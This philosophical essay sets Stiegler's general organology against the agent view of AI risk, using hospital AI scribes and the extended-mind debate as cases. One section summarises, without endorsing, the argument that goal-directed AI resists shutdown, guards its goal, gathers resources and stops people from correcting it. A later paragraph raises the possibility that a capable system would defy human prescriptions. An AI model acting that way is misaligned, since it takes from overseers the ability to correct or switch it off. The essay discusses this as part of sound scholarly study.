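# General organology: treating AI as an organ of human society rather than as a goal-directed agent

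## What it means to call AI an organ rather than an agent

General organology is a theory of technology that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) developed from the early 2000s until his death. It treats bodily organs, artificial objects and social institutions as three kinds of organ that form and transform one another. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the theory is a way of studying how a system changes people's abilities and the knowledge they share. Much research on AI risk instead treats a capable AI system as an agent, something that pursues a goal, and examines what would follow if the goal were wrong.

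### One hospital, described twice

A hospital's purchase of an AI scribe illustrates the difference. The software transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and arranges the text as a clinical note, which the doctor then reads, corrects and signs. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) reports that commercial products generate a note of reasonable quality about a minute after a fifteen-minute visit. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, called scribes "all the rage" in her reply to a patient who had agreed to the recording but felt uneasy afterwards.

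Doctors have good reason to want an AI scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a 2025 study at several centres, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after thirty days with a scribe. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but scribes also reduced task load and exhaustion in a randomised trial of 238 physicians, described in the 2026 review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*.

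Someone who takes the agent view would examine the scribe's target. Its maker has tuned it to produce notes that do well on some measure, which may differ from what doctors and patients need. The most obvious candidate is billing. According to an interview in *Research Insights*, published by the American health-policy foundation NIHCM, many vendors promote scribes as a way to bill at higher intensity, and some advertise that their scribes can maximise the number and severity of recorded diagnoses. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that scribe use was associated with higher revenue. They could not tell whether doctors had provided more care or only coded it differently, and they studied only early volunteers in a single health system.

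Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, ran a commercial scribe on recordings of Yale medical students examining people trained to play patients. In the section for the patient's main complaint, only 8 of 47 AI notes included how long the symptom had lasted. Most of the students found the AI note more concise than their own, and just over half thought it left out important details. One possible explanation is that the maker rewarded short notes. If so, the omissions would reflect a small mismatch between the scribe's target and its purpose, and the remedy would be to correct the target.

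On the organ view, the note an AI scribe produces matters less than what happens to the doctor who no longer writes it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro regard the note as an aid to reasoning as well as a record, because a clinician who summarises a visit is sorting what matters and testing hypotheses. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) reports educators' warnings of "never-skilling", in which trainees who receive a scribe too early may never acquire the reasoning that note-writing teaches. The record changes too. Other software, including other AI tools, reads the notes, so omissions are passed on to it. In one survey that Coiera and Fraile-Navarro discuss, a meaningful share of patients indicated that they might withhold sensitive information from an always-listening device.

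The hospital's rules also set who may use the scribe, who answers for its mistakes, and how many more patients a doctor must see in the time saved. Every physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026) expected AI to become ubiquitous in health care. Several who had declined the scribe thought they would eventually have to use AI, and many interviewees attributed the trend to organisational pressure for productivity. Regulators have mostly not intervened, because many scribes fall outside the usual definition of a medical device.

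There is still little evidence that people lose skill by using AI. At Yale, students wrote a note unaided, then revised it with an AI-written note in hand, and blinded raters scored both versions on ten elements. Only the score for the main complaint fell noticeably. Nine of the twelve weakest students improved and eight of the twelve strongest declined, which is roughly what chance produces when the same people are scored twice. This is reassuring, but only about a single exercise in which students wrote before seeing the AI note. Talwalkar and colleagues had no group that started from the AI draft, so we don't know how much writing first contributed, or what years of use would do.

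Suppose, though, that the vendor removed every fault in the scribe's target, and the scribe produced exactly the note that doctor, patient and hospital would want. Someone who sees the scribe as an agent would have no complaint left, but someone who sees it as an organ would, if anything, worry more, because a doctor has the least reason to think about a perfect draft.

### From a slightly wrong goal to a conflict with people

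A goal-directed agent is a system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it selects actions to bring about some outcome. This definition resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and it doesn't require the system to have consciousness or desires. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming it will choose strong ones than by tracing its code. In decision theory, an idealised agent assigns a utility U(o) to each possible outcome o and picks the action a that maximises the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

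Three authors gave the argument from goals to risk its familiar form. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out its core in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded it in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it in *Human Compatible* in 2019.

1. Developers build systems that are very good at finding actions that achieve an objective. Competence does not bring good aims with it: Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

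2. The objective is slightly wrong, because people cannot write down everything they care about. Russell explains why a small omission can cost a lot. If the objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe a situation, an optimiser will often push the other n − k to extreme values, and one of those may be something people value.

3. Nearly any final goal gives a system reason to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because a robot that is off wins no games.

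4. People who notice the error will want to correct the system or shut it down, and they need some of the same resources. The system now has a reason to stop them.

5. If the system is the more capable party, people may lose.

The argument stops applying to the hospital's scribe at the third step. The scribe drafts a note and stops, and it has no plan continuing from one patient to the next that staying switched on would help it carry out. A wrong target can still do harm, but the hospital can change the settings or cancel the contract. The argument requires systems that pursue objectives over long periods with room to act. How far the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 fit that description has to be judged from the incident record.

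In the argument, people first supply the goal and later become an obstacle to it, but their abilities stay constant throughout. Stiegler's theory starts with changes in those abilities.

### Stiegler and Plato's myth of writing

Stiegler came to philosophy in prison. He had kept goats and run a jazz club before he began robbing banks, according to *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020* in Radical Philosophy, and the police caught him on his fourth attempt. He read Husserl during his five years in prison, left in 1983, and did a doctorate with the philosopher Jacques Derrida that became the first volume of *Technics and Time* in 1994. He later directed IRCAM, the music research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for public direction of what it called "technologies of the spirit" and had more than 40,000 members at its peak.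 Its practical counterpart was the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which developed cultural and educational software. According to IRI, the Centre Pompidou created it in 2006 at Stiegler's prompting, and it became an independent association in August 2008. It remained his main base until he died in August 2020.

Two of his central terms, pharmakon and proletarianization, lead back to a story near the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*. The philosopher Anne Alombert retells it with language models in mind in her 2025 essay *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* The god Theuth offers his invention, writing, to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for memory. Living memory is inexact and dies with its owner, whereas a text can last longer. Thamus answers that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will repeat things they have not understood.

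Plato's word for writing is *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Derrida made it a philosophical term, and Stiegler extended it to every technical object. The term implies that the same property of a tool both helps and harms, which is a stronger claim than that tools have good and bad uses. Because writing relieves readers of the need to remember, they may stop remembering. Similarly, a scribe relieves the doctor of composing the note but also takes away the practice that composing it provided.

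In *Bernard Stiegler* (2024), an interview by Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, Stiegler explains that "tool" refers to an object and "pharmakon" to a relationship, so how toxic a thing is depends on the situation and on what its users know. An experienced person can take morphine briefly and at the right dose, which he calls adoption, while an inexperienced person only adapts to the drug and may become addicted. He denies that any pharmakon is bad in itself, even the atomic bomb. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary*, however, accepts that a society may have to prohibit a pharmakon it cannot adopt safely, and names nuclear power as the case that raises this question. The difference matters for AI because some people who accept the argument from goals conclude that nobody should build certain systems, whatever the rules for using them.

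Proletarianization is the loss of knowledge by people whose skill has passed into a machine or procedure. Stiegler defines the proletarian by this loss of know-how, whereas Marx defines him by his lack of means of production, so for Stiegler a well-paid hospital consultant can qualify. Stiegler's essay *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis* (Ars Industrialis) treats Thamus's warning as the earliest account of the process. The same thing happens to gestures in the factory, where a machine reproduces the worker's movements and the person who tends it no longer has to know them. Stiegler's everyday examples are the driver who follows satellite navigation and the person who loses a phone and discovers that the numbers were stored only there.

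Stiegler does not side with Thamus, however. The same essay recalls the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, who works out a geometrical proof with the help of a figure drawn in sand. The boy's attention wanders and his thoughts fade, so he needs the figure to keep each step in view and reach the proof. On this account, human thought has relied on outside supports from the beginning, and using one does not in itself cause the loss. Knowledge is lost when know-how passes into machines and, as Radical Philosophy summarises the idea, users take no knowledge back in. Writing a clinical note helped the doctor think through the case, as drawing in the sand helped the boy, whereas an AI scribe gives the doctor a finished note without that work.

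Medicine has faced this problem before and has usually managed it. In 1968 the physician Lawrence Weed introduced a note in four fixed parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, an assessment and a plan. The format risked squeezing out the doctor's own narrative, but teachers used it to teach clinical reasoning, which is adoption in Stiegler's sense. Chen and colleagues also compare today's worries with those of the early critics of writing, but they think AI may differ because it can take over the reasoning as well as the paperwork. Alombert similarly argues that people who have a language model write for them hand over expression as well as memory. Both claims are plausible, but Thamus's warnings about writing have held up poorly, so these claims need to be tested before anyone bases policy on them.

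### Rivals, or two levels of description

Alombert treats the two views as rivals. She argues that the fear of digital minds threatening humanity is a mythology that distracts from an industrial revolution in mental work. She cites the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who objected to picturing machines as doubles of man with a soul of their own, and Georges Canguilhem, who argued that talk of artificial brains conceals the decision-makers behind the machine. Canguilhem's complaint has some force in the hospital, where asking what the scribe optimises can quickly become a way to avoid asking what the vendor and the finance office want. But it doesn't answer Omohundro, because none of the five steps involves a mind. Russell insists that the danger comes from competence and has nothing to do with consciousness.

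Thinkers close to Stiegler disagree about what AI systems are. In *Too Soon / Too Late*, a memorial lecture for Stiegler, Ross (2023) sets out three positions on systems like ChatGPT. Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo hold that such systems neither learn nor invent. Catherine Malabou sees a creative dimension in machine learning, and Yuk Hui describes recursive machines that improve their own model of decision-making. If Alombert and Longo are right, "agent" is a loose metaphor, but their 2023 claim is hard to maintain for the systems of 2026. If Hui is right, a technical organ could also be a goal-directed agent.

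An AI system could be both an agent and an organ, just as a doctor pursues goals and is also part of a hospital. Calling the system an agent would describe how it behaves, while calling it an organ would describe the larger arrangement it belongs to.

This reconciliation is harder to sustain when it comes to what people want. The agent view judges a system's goal by comparing it with human preferences, but using the system can change those preferences. A doctor who never learned to write notes will not miss the skill and may honestly say she is satisfied with every draft the system produces. Russell discusses this problem in recommendation algorithms that make their users more predictable, and he treats it as a complication in matching machines to preferences. Stiegler's objection is more basic, because he holds that people and their tools have always shaped one another, so people never had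 preferences independent of their tools for a machine to match.

The other difficulty for the organ view is control, since its remedies are prescriptions for how people use AI. A hospital can require residents to write their own notes before they receive a scribe, or follow *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) and choose a scribe that prompts the doctor to confirm key assessments instead of filling them in. These prescriptions assume that the technical organ does not work against them, and the argument from goals gives a reason to doubt that a capable enough system would comply. The organ view and the agent view may be rivals, so that evidence for one counts against the other, or they may describe the same systems at different levels, each leaving out a danger that the other covers.

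## How Stiegler built general organology, 1994 to 2006

Organology ordinarily means the study of musical instruments. Its best-known product is the classification that Erich von Hornbostel and Curt Sachs published in 1914, which sorts instruments from every culture by what vibrates to make the sound. Stiegler directed IRCAM from 2002 to 2005, according to the sound-ecology network CENSE, and worked there among specialists in musical technology. Lindberg (2024) writes in *Bernard Stiegler's Love of Music* that the post attracted him because IRCAM invented technologies for composers' needs rather than for commerce. His theory took its name and final shape in these years, but he had published its central argument, about flint tools and the human brain, in 1994.

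### From musical instruments to organs in general

As director, Stiegler complained in *Bouillonnements organologiques et enseignement musical* ("organological ferment and music teaching") that organologists only classified instruments. Instruments alone could not explain what had happened to Western music. Once musicians wrote on a staff, a composer could work on a piece outside the time it takes to play, and could separate it into notes and recombine them. Composing became a different activity from performing, and composers wanted richer materials. A few centuries later, makers produced many new instruments, and Stiegler thinks the two developments must be connected. He infers this from the order of events, with little direct evidence, but it seems reasonable that anyone who studies instruments should also study notation, recordings and teaching methods.

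His most detailed case is the phonograph, which Edison invented in 1877. In the nineteenth century the piano was the main instrument for listening as well as for playing. Someone who wanted to hear a score at home had to read and play it, so listeners trained their ears together with their eyes and hands. Playing a record requires neither skill, and listeners generally stopped learning to read music. But people who replayed recordings to analyse them gained a new skill. Charlie Parker trained his ear and his playing by replaying Lester Young on a hand-cranked phonograph. The composer Béla Bartók credited Edison with the modern science of folk music, because researchers could slow a recording down to study it.

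Stiegler extended the idea beyond music in *Le circuit du désir musical* (Stiegler and Donin, 2004), an interview with the musicologist Nicolas Donin. General organology would combine the psychology and physiology of the body's organs, the technology of artificial organs, and the sociology and anthropology of human organisations. The name fits because the Greek *organon* meant a tool or instrument as well as a part of the body.

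### What he took from other thinkers

According to the French review La Vie des idées (2013), Stiegler took the phrase "general organology" from Georges Canguilhem's essay "Machine and Organism" and used it in the two volumes of *Symbolic Misery* (2004 and 2005). Since Descartes, many philosophers had explained living bodies as machines. Canguilhem instead explained machines as extensions of life, because a machine has a purpose only because some living being gave it one. He also observed that organs are more flexible than machine parts, since one organ can sometimes take over the work of another.

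Stiegler took his history of human evolution from the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that it began with the feet. Upright posture freed the hands to make tools, and hands that could grasp freed the mouth for speech. In *Évolution et techniques*, two volumes published in 1943 and 1945, Leroi-Gourhan had also introduced the "technical tendency", which Johnson (2022) identifies as central to Stiegler's later analysis. Wherever people make axes they tend to fit handles to them, and wherever it rains they tend to build sloping roofs, though the particular form of the axe or roof differs from one people to another.

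Stiegler took the idea of a technical system from the historian Bertrand Gille. A technical system is a set of techniques that depend on one another and settle into a rough balance. Steam engines, for example, needed coal and iron, and mines needed steam engines to pump out water. When a system reaches its limits, inventors have reason to look for a way past them, though nobody can predict what they will find. Ross (2020), in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1*, calls this a loose form of technical determinism.

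Gilbert Simondon argued that technical objects tend to become more "concrete", meaning that their parts take on several functions at once and work together more closely. In an air-cooled engine, for instance, the fins that carry heat away also stiffen the cylinder. Simondon wanted a new discipline, "mechanology", whose specialists would understand machines in a way that engineers and factory owners usually did not. He believed that people assist this development more than they direct it, but he traced invention to a human ability to anticipate. Stiegler disagreed about where that ability came from.

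### A memory outside the body

An animal inherits its genes and stores what it learns in its nervous system. Learning does not rewrite the genes, so an individual's experience is normally lost to its species when it dies. In *Technics and Time, 1* (1994, translated 1998), Stiegler argues that stone tools added a third kind of memory. A flint keeps the shape its maker's gestures gave it, and someone born later can learn from it how to cut and perhaps how to make another. He called this process epiphylogenesis, from "epigenesis", here the shaping of an individual by experience, and "phylogenesis", the evolution of a lineage. Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, describes it more simply as the preservation of experience in technical objects.

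Stiegler then offers a bolder hypothesis, that tools shaped the evolution of the human brain. People with flints hunt and defend themselves differently from people without them, so natural selection acts on them differently. A mutation in the cortex that helps someone use tools gives a greater advantage in a group that has tools. As brains change, people make better flints, which change selection again. In this account, tools only affect which genes spread, and children don't genetically inherit the skills their parents learned.

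Stiegler concludes that we cannot say whether the cortex made the flint possible or the reverse. In his shorthand, the "who" and the "what" invent each other. He answers Simondon with the same idea, arguing that people became able to anticipate by living with tools, so anticipation cannot be a purely human power that existed before tools. He criticises Leroi-Gourhan on similar grounds for dating society from the point when the brain had almost finished evolving. Anyone who shapes a flint already has a future use in mind and, Stiegler argues, already belongs to a group that passes techniques on.

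Later work supports Stiegler's general idea better than some of his details. Gorny and Radman (2022), in *The Epiphylogenetic Turn and Architecture*, relate the idea to niche construction, the biological theory that organisms alter their surroundings and thereby the selection pressures on their descendants. In 2015 archaeologists reported stone tools from Lomekwi in Kenya that are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known fossil of the genus *Homo*. But Stiegler's sequence starts with "Zinjanthropus", which palaeoanthropologists now place on a side branch of the human family. He also draws too sharp a line between people and other animals. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders and handling the stones they leave behind, so some experience outlasts the individual among chimpanzees too. Gorny and Radman accept that the difference is one of degree.

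### Hearing the same record twice

Stiegler reached the same third memory through the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who asked in lectures in 1905 how anyone can hear a melody when the notes come one at a time. Husserl answered that the notes just past remain present in the current one. Lindberg explains that an A is a tone of 440 hertz, but in a melody a listener hears it as an interval from the C or D before it. Husserl called this primary retention and distinguished it from secondary retention, the recollection of something that is over, such as yesterday's concert. Stiegler added tertiary retention, memory held in a material support such as a score, a disc or a book.

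Husserl thought of primary retention as part of perception, separate from recollection. Stiegler disputes this with an experiment anyone can repeat. Someone plays a recording twice and hears it differently the second time, perhaps noticing a bass line she had missed. The recording hasn't changed, so the difference must come from her, because she now remembers the first hearing. Her memory therefore helps to select what she retains from the sounds she hears. In the interview, Stiegler and Donin stress that this situation was new. Before 1877 no performance could be the same twice, so a listener who heard something new could always suppose that the musicians had played it differently.

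The experiment shows that secondary retention affects primary retention. It also involves tertiary retention, because the record supplied the memory that changed the second hearing. More generally, musical expectations come from a culture full of scores and instruments. Western listeners expect a melody in C major to end on C, even if they cannot read music. Stiegler drew the political conclusion that an industry that supplies the same songs to millions of people also influences what they will expect and notice.

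However, the experiment does not establish how much the recording itself contributes, because a person who hears a friend sing the same tune twice will also hear more the second time. The recording makes the effect easy to isolate, but Stiegler needs the broader evidence about musical culture to show that technical objects shape perception in general.

### How the organs form one another

Stiegler's lecture *Desire and Knowledge*, which restates part of *Symbolic Misery*, brings these ideas together. It treats the three kinds of organ as three levels. The bodily organs include the brain, and the social organs include families and systems of law. Stiegler presents general organology as Simondon's mechanology extended to include living things.

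The relations between these organs are "transductive", Simondon's word for a relation that constitutes the things it relates. For example, before musical notation, the person who made the music was generally the person who played it. Notation created two roles, a composer who writes the score and a performer who interprets it, and each makes sense only in relation to the other.

Because organs depend on one another, none has a fixed function. When human ancestors stood upright, they largely stopped using their hands to move around and began using them to make things. They still used their feet to walk, and eventually to dance. Freud had noticed that the sense of smell lost importance once the nose was no longer near the ground, and Stiegler applied the same reasoning to the brain. As people stored memories in objects and later used objects to calculate, the brain did less of that work. It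 also took on new work, because people who learn from those objects form new neural connections. In *On the Origin of Aisthesis by Means of Artificial Selection*, Moore (2017) adds that a tool changes experience as well as ability, since what the body senses acquires new meaning through the tool's use.

Stiegler calls the two sides of this change defunctionalization and refunctionalization. Losing a function is therefore not a harm in itself. A doctor who stops writing clinical notes has lost a function, and general organology directs attention to whether she gains another. That depends partly on what the hospital does with the time saved.

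The lecture also describes three linked processes of individuation, in which a person, a group and a technical system each become what they are:

1. A person becomes an "I" by adopting the past of a "we". The past need not be that of the person's ancestors. Stiegler's example is the grandson of a German immigrant who recognises himself in a history his family did not live through.

2. The group changes only through its members, who often disagree about what it is. Neither the person nor the group ever reaches a finished state, because every tendency towards unity meets a tendency against it.

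3. People can adopt a past they did not live because objects preserve it. Those objects belong to a technical system, which is changing too. A rifle, for example, works only as part of a larger set of techniques. Stiegler argues that this system helped make possible the disciplinary society that Michel Foucault described.

4. Institutions select which of the preserved traces people will absorb. A school does this when it chooses which books children read, and so do the bodies that license professions or broadcast programmes.

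These processes need one another, but they do not keep the same pace.

### When technology changes faster than institutions

Gille thought that industrial society had made invention a permanent activity. Firms and governments plan for it, investors calculate its returns, and everyone else has to adapt as occupations, skills and inherited knowledge change or disappear. In 1994 Stiegler followed Gille in describing the result as a divorce between the rhythms of technical and cultural change. The American sociologist William Ogburn had described something similar in 1922 as "cultural lag". Unlike Ogburn, Stiegler held that culture was technical from the beginning, so he saw maladjustment as a strain between parts of one arrangement.

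The phonograph is again an example. It appeared five years before the French law of 1882 on free and compulsory schooling. Stiegler reports that at the end of the century, the head of a commission on music teaching wanted to keep it out of schools because it gave deep pleasure without any study. It did, but a school that excluded the phonograph could not teach children to listen to recordings analytically, as Parker later taught himself to do, and the recording industry had little reason to teach them.

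Sometimes a society can correct such a mismatch with a new rule or a new course. Stiegler takes from the economist René Passet the idea that systems also reach limits that require deeper change, for instance when needs are saturated or an industry uses a natural resource faster than it can renew itself. People then have to revise the principles on which the system runs, which Stiegler calls a revolution. But he gives no measure of the speed of technical or social change, so it is hard to tell when an ordinary delay has become a maladjustment of this kind.

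### The analysis applied to alphabetic writing

In a lecture of 2016 in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) described general organology as a set of rules for analysing human facts at the bodily, technical and social levels together. By then he also used the biologist Alfred Lotka's idea of exosomatic evolution to explain how artificial organs arise. He did not supply a step-by-step method, but the theory implies five questions:

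1. What does the technical organ store or do that living people previously had to remember or do themselves?
2. Which functions do the body's organs lose, and which do they gain?
3. Which institutions teach, require or restrict its use, and how do they change?
4. What does each organ need from the others in order to work?
5. Which is changing fastest, and who bears the cost while the others catch up?

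Alphabetic writing is a good test because its effects have had time to appear. Around the eighth century BC, Greeks adapted the Phoenician script and used some of its letters for vowels. A reader could then recover the wording of a speech without having heard it. The alphabet also divided the flow of speech into separate signs, a process Stiegler calls grammatization. Different readers could return to the same words and argue about what they meant. Stiegler and Donin connect this stable text with the rise of grammar, rhetoric and poetics as disciplines.

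In the body, the hand learned to form letters and the eye learned to recognise them. People needed verse less as an aid to memory, which was part of what worried Thamus in the *Phaedrus*. In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found evidence that literacy also changes the brain. They scanned 63 adults, some of whom had learned to read as children, some as adults and some not at all. Literacy strengthened the response to written words in a region of the left visual cortex and slightly reduced the response to faces at the same spot. It also strengthened visual responses more broadly and changed how the brain processed speech. This fits Stiegler's account well, because a small loss of function accompanied larger gains and most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

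The school was the most important new social organ. Stiegler argues that the Greeks would never have created citizenship without the *grammatistes*, the teacher of letters. That is probably too strong, since many citizens read poorly or not at all. Still, a city that displayed its laws in writing gave people a reason to learn to read them and a way to challenge an official who misquoted them.

Each organ depended on the others. People had to be taught to read, so writing required teachers. Teachers needed materials cheap enough for practice and families that could spare a child from work. Written laws required courts that would accept the text as authoritative and readers who could apply it to cases lawmakers had not foreseen. Readers also had to learn to question a text that could not answer them, the difficulty Socrates raises in the *Phaedrus*.

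These adjustments took centuries. In his 1985 essay *Technology and Media*, Stiegler (2025) calls Greek linear writing the first "new technology" and argues that it produced a crisis that peaked with the Sophists, the travelling teachers of persuasion. Athenians could pay a professional to write their court speeches, which gave wealthy litigants an advantage. Plato's philosophy was partly a response to this crisis, but it came some three hundred years after the alphabet.

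### What causes what

Stiegler writes that the technical system does not determine human evolution, because it develops only together with living bodies and social structures. He therefore rejects a reading of this history in which the alphabet produced schools, laws and philosophy. Yet in the same passage he calls technical change the driving force of change in the human environment, and later in the lecture he says that technics gradually comes to dominate the evolution of the brain.

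These statements are compatible if he is making two separate claims. The first is about what an organ is. Hands existed long before pens, but a writing hand and a usable pen each require the other, so asking whether the pen caused the writing hand is a little like asking whether buyers cause sellers. The second is about causes in the ordinary sense. A new technical organ makes some abilities and institutions possible and others harder to maintain, but institutions influence which possibilities people take up, so technology can often change first without determining the result.

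Comparing places that had the same technique but different institutions can test the causal claim. Athens and Sparta both had the alphabet, but Athens displayed many of its laws in writing, while Sparta, according to Plutarch, forbade written laws. Better evidence comes from Liberia, where the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people in the 1970s. The Vai had their own script, which they learned from relatives and friends outside school and used mainly for letters and records. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that people who read only this script did little better than non-readers on general tests of reasoning. They did better on some tasks that resembled their everyday use of the script, while people who had attended school were much better at explaining their reasoning.

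The Vai results are evidence against the idea that writing changes minds in the same way everywhere, and they support Stiegler's insistence on the social level. They do not show how much each organ contributes in a particular case, and Stiegler offers no method for working that out. But his position does rule out a technology that has the same effects under every institution, as well as one whose effects an institution can choose freely.

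## The extended mind and distributed cognition, from 1995

Within four years of Stiegler's 1994 argument about flints and the brain, two works in English also placed part of human thinking outside the head. Hutchins (1995) described in *Cognition in the Wild* how navigators on a warship think as a team, and Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. People who write about AI in English are far more likely to cite these theories, distributed cognition and the extended mind, than general organology.

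### How a ship's crew fixes its position

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, boarded a US Navy ship in 1980 to study the sailors who ran its steam engines. He spent his last hours aboard on the bridge, partly for the fresh air, and the navigators interested him more. In open water one person can usually do their work. Near land it takes a team, of up to ten people on the ship that became his main case, and they normally fix the ship's position every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle:

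1. Two sailors stand on opposite sides of the ship, each with a telescopic sight that shows compass bearings. At a signal they sight three landmarks and read out the bearings over an intercom.

2. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.

3. A plotter draws each bearing on the chart with an instrument like a protractor. If a lighthouse bears 045 degrees, or north-east, the ship must lie on a line running south-west from the lighthouse.

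4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, which gives the navigators something to check against the chart.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always draws three. These usually form a small triangle rather than meeting at a single point, and a large triangle means that at least one bearing is wrong.

Nobody on the ship carries out the whole computation. The sailor at the sight finds a landmark and reads three digits without having to think about where the ship is. The plotter, who sights nothing, uses the digits to mark the ship's position on a chart that contains the work of generations of surveyors. Hutchins therefore treats the team and its instruments as the system that computes. He also denies that the instruments amplify anyone's abilities. A chart and a protractor turn a trigonometry problem into lining up an edge and drawing a line, which requires different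 abilities. Stiegler makes much the same point when he writes that organs lose some functions and gain others.

The team also trains its own replacements. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly many mistakes on the ships they observed, but the teams caught and corrected almost all of them. One reason is that novices start by taking bearings and move on to plotting, so a plotter who sees a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Nobody seems to have designed this career path to help catch errors.

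The best evidence that a team can know something its members don't comes from a ship's crew whose main gyrocompass failed. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the crew had to work out each true bearing by hand, adding the magnetic compass heading, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the landmark's bearing relative to the bow. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Much of it arose as each man adjusted to the numbers that reached him, and Hutchins concludes that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. This is only one incident, but he recorded it closely enough to show the arrangement emerging.

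### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the mental rotation as thinking. Under their rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, a process in the world counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive in the head.

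They then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as her memory guides her. They list four features of his case:

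1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on it and trusting of it. Another person could meet them, however, such as a spouse who remembers names for both partners.

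### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued since 2001 that this reasoning mistakes interacting with a mind for being part of one. They joke that if someone asks why a pencil thought that two and two make four, Clark must answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. In their view, a process is cognitive only if it involves representations that have meaning without relying on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people agree on how to read it. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list.

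Clark replies that the pencil doesn't have to think, any more than a single neuron does, because his claim is about the whole system. He also points out that people sometimes reason by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is set by convention even though the image is in the head. As for the patterns, a creature whose brain stored pages of text like photographs would surely still have a memory. These are good replies to the proposed tests, but they don't explain which couplings are close enough to count. Clark and Chalmers offer their four conditions as a description of Otto's case and don't argue that they mark the boundary of the mind.

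A later group of philosophers, including John Sutton and Richard Menary, relies less on similarity. Sutton argues that a notebook is useful because it is unlike memory: its entries stay as they are, and the owner can rearrange them. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". This describes most tools more accurately, but it gives up the resemblance between Otto and Inga that made the original case persuasive. An opponent can agree that brain and notebook work closely together and still say that only the brain thinks. The dispute is then largely about how to use the word "cognitive", and most practical questions about AI don't depend on it.

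### Applying the theory to generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clark compares fears that AI will make people stupid with Plato's worries about writing. He thinks both assume that the mind stops at the skull, whereas people have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more original moves after programs surpassed them. He also thinks users must become much better at judging when to trust an AI system. According to New Scientist, Clark doesn't regard handing mental work to devices as good or bad in itself, though he worries about what happens to people who depend on online services if those services go down.

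Suppose a housing adviser at a charity uses a chatbot to write letters to landlords and to recall what she agreed with a tenant last month. If the chatbot searches notes that she wrote herself, its memory may meet all four of Otto's conditions. But if it answers a question about eviction law from its training, it fails the fourth condition because she has never endorsed the information. In an interview excerpted by the education researcher Downes, Clark predicts that people will "routinely extend" their minds with personalised AI.

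The drafting fits less well, because a letter isn't a stored belief and the chatbot helps to decide what she will say. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title phrase for such cases, which it places between intending something and extending one's mind with a tool. The risks it discusses include unequal power, creative atrophy and alienation. *The extended hollowed mind* similarly distinguishes retrieval, which is often sensible to hand over, from synthesis and argument, where users may skip the effort that would have built their ability to reason. By that standard, the adviser has more reason to worry about her letters than about her forgotten appointments, at least until experiments on skill show otherwise.

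Trust causes a deeper problem for the theory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way that teams of people and AI fail. An adviser who uses the chatbot well will check its answers, but then it no longer meets the third condition, automatic endorsement, and she is consulting it as she might consult a colleague. The chatbot therefore meets the classical conditions for being part of her mind most clearly when she is using it badly. Otto can trust his notebook more because it cannot produce plausible entries that he never wrote.

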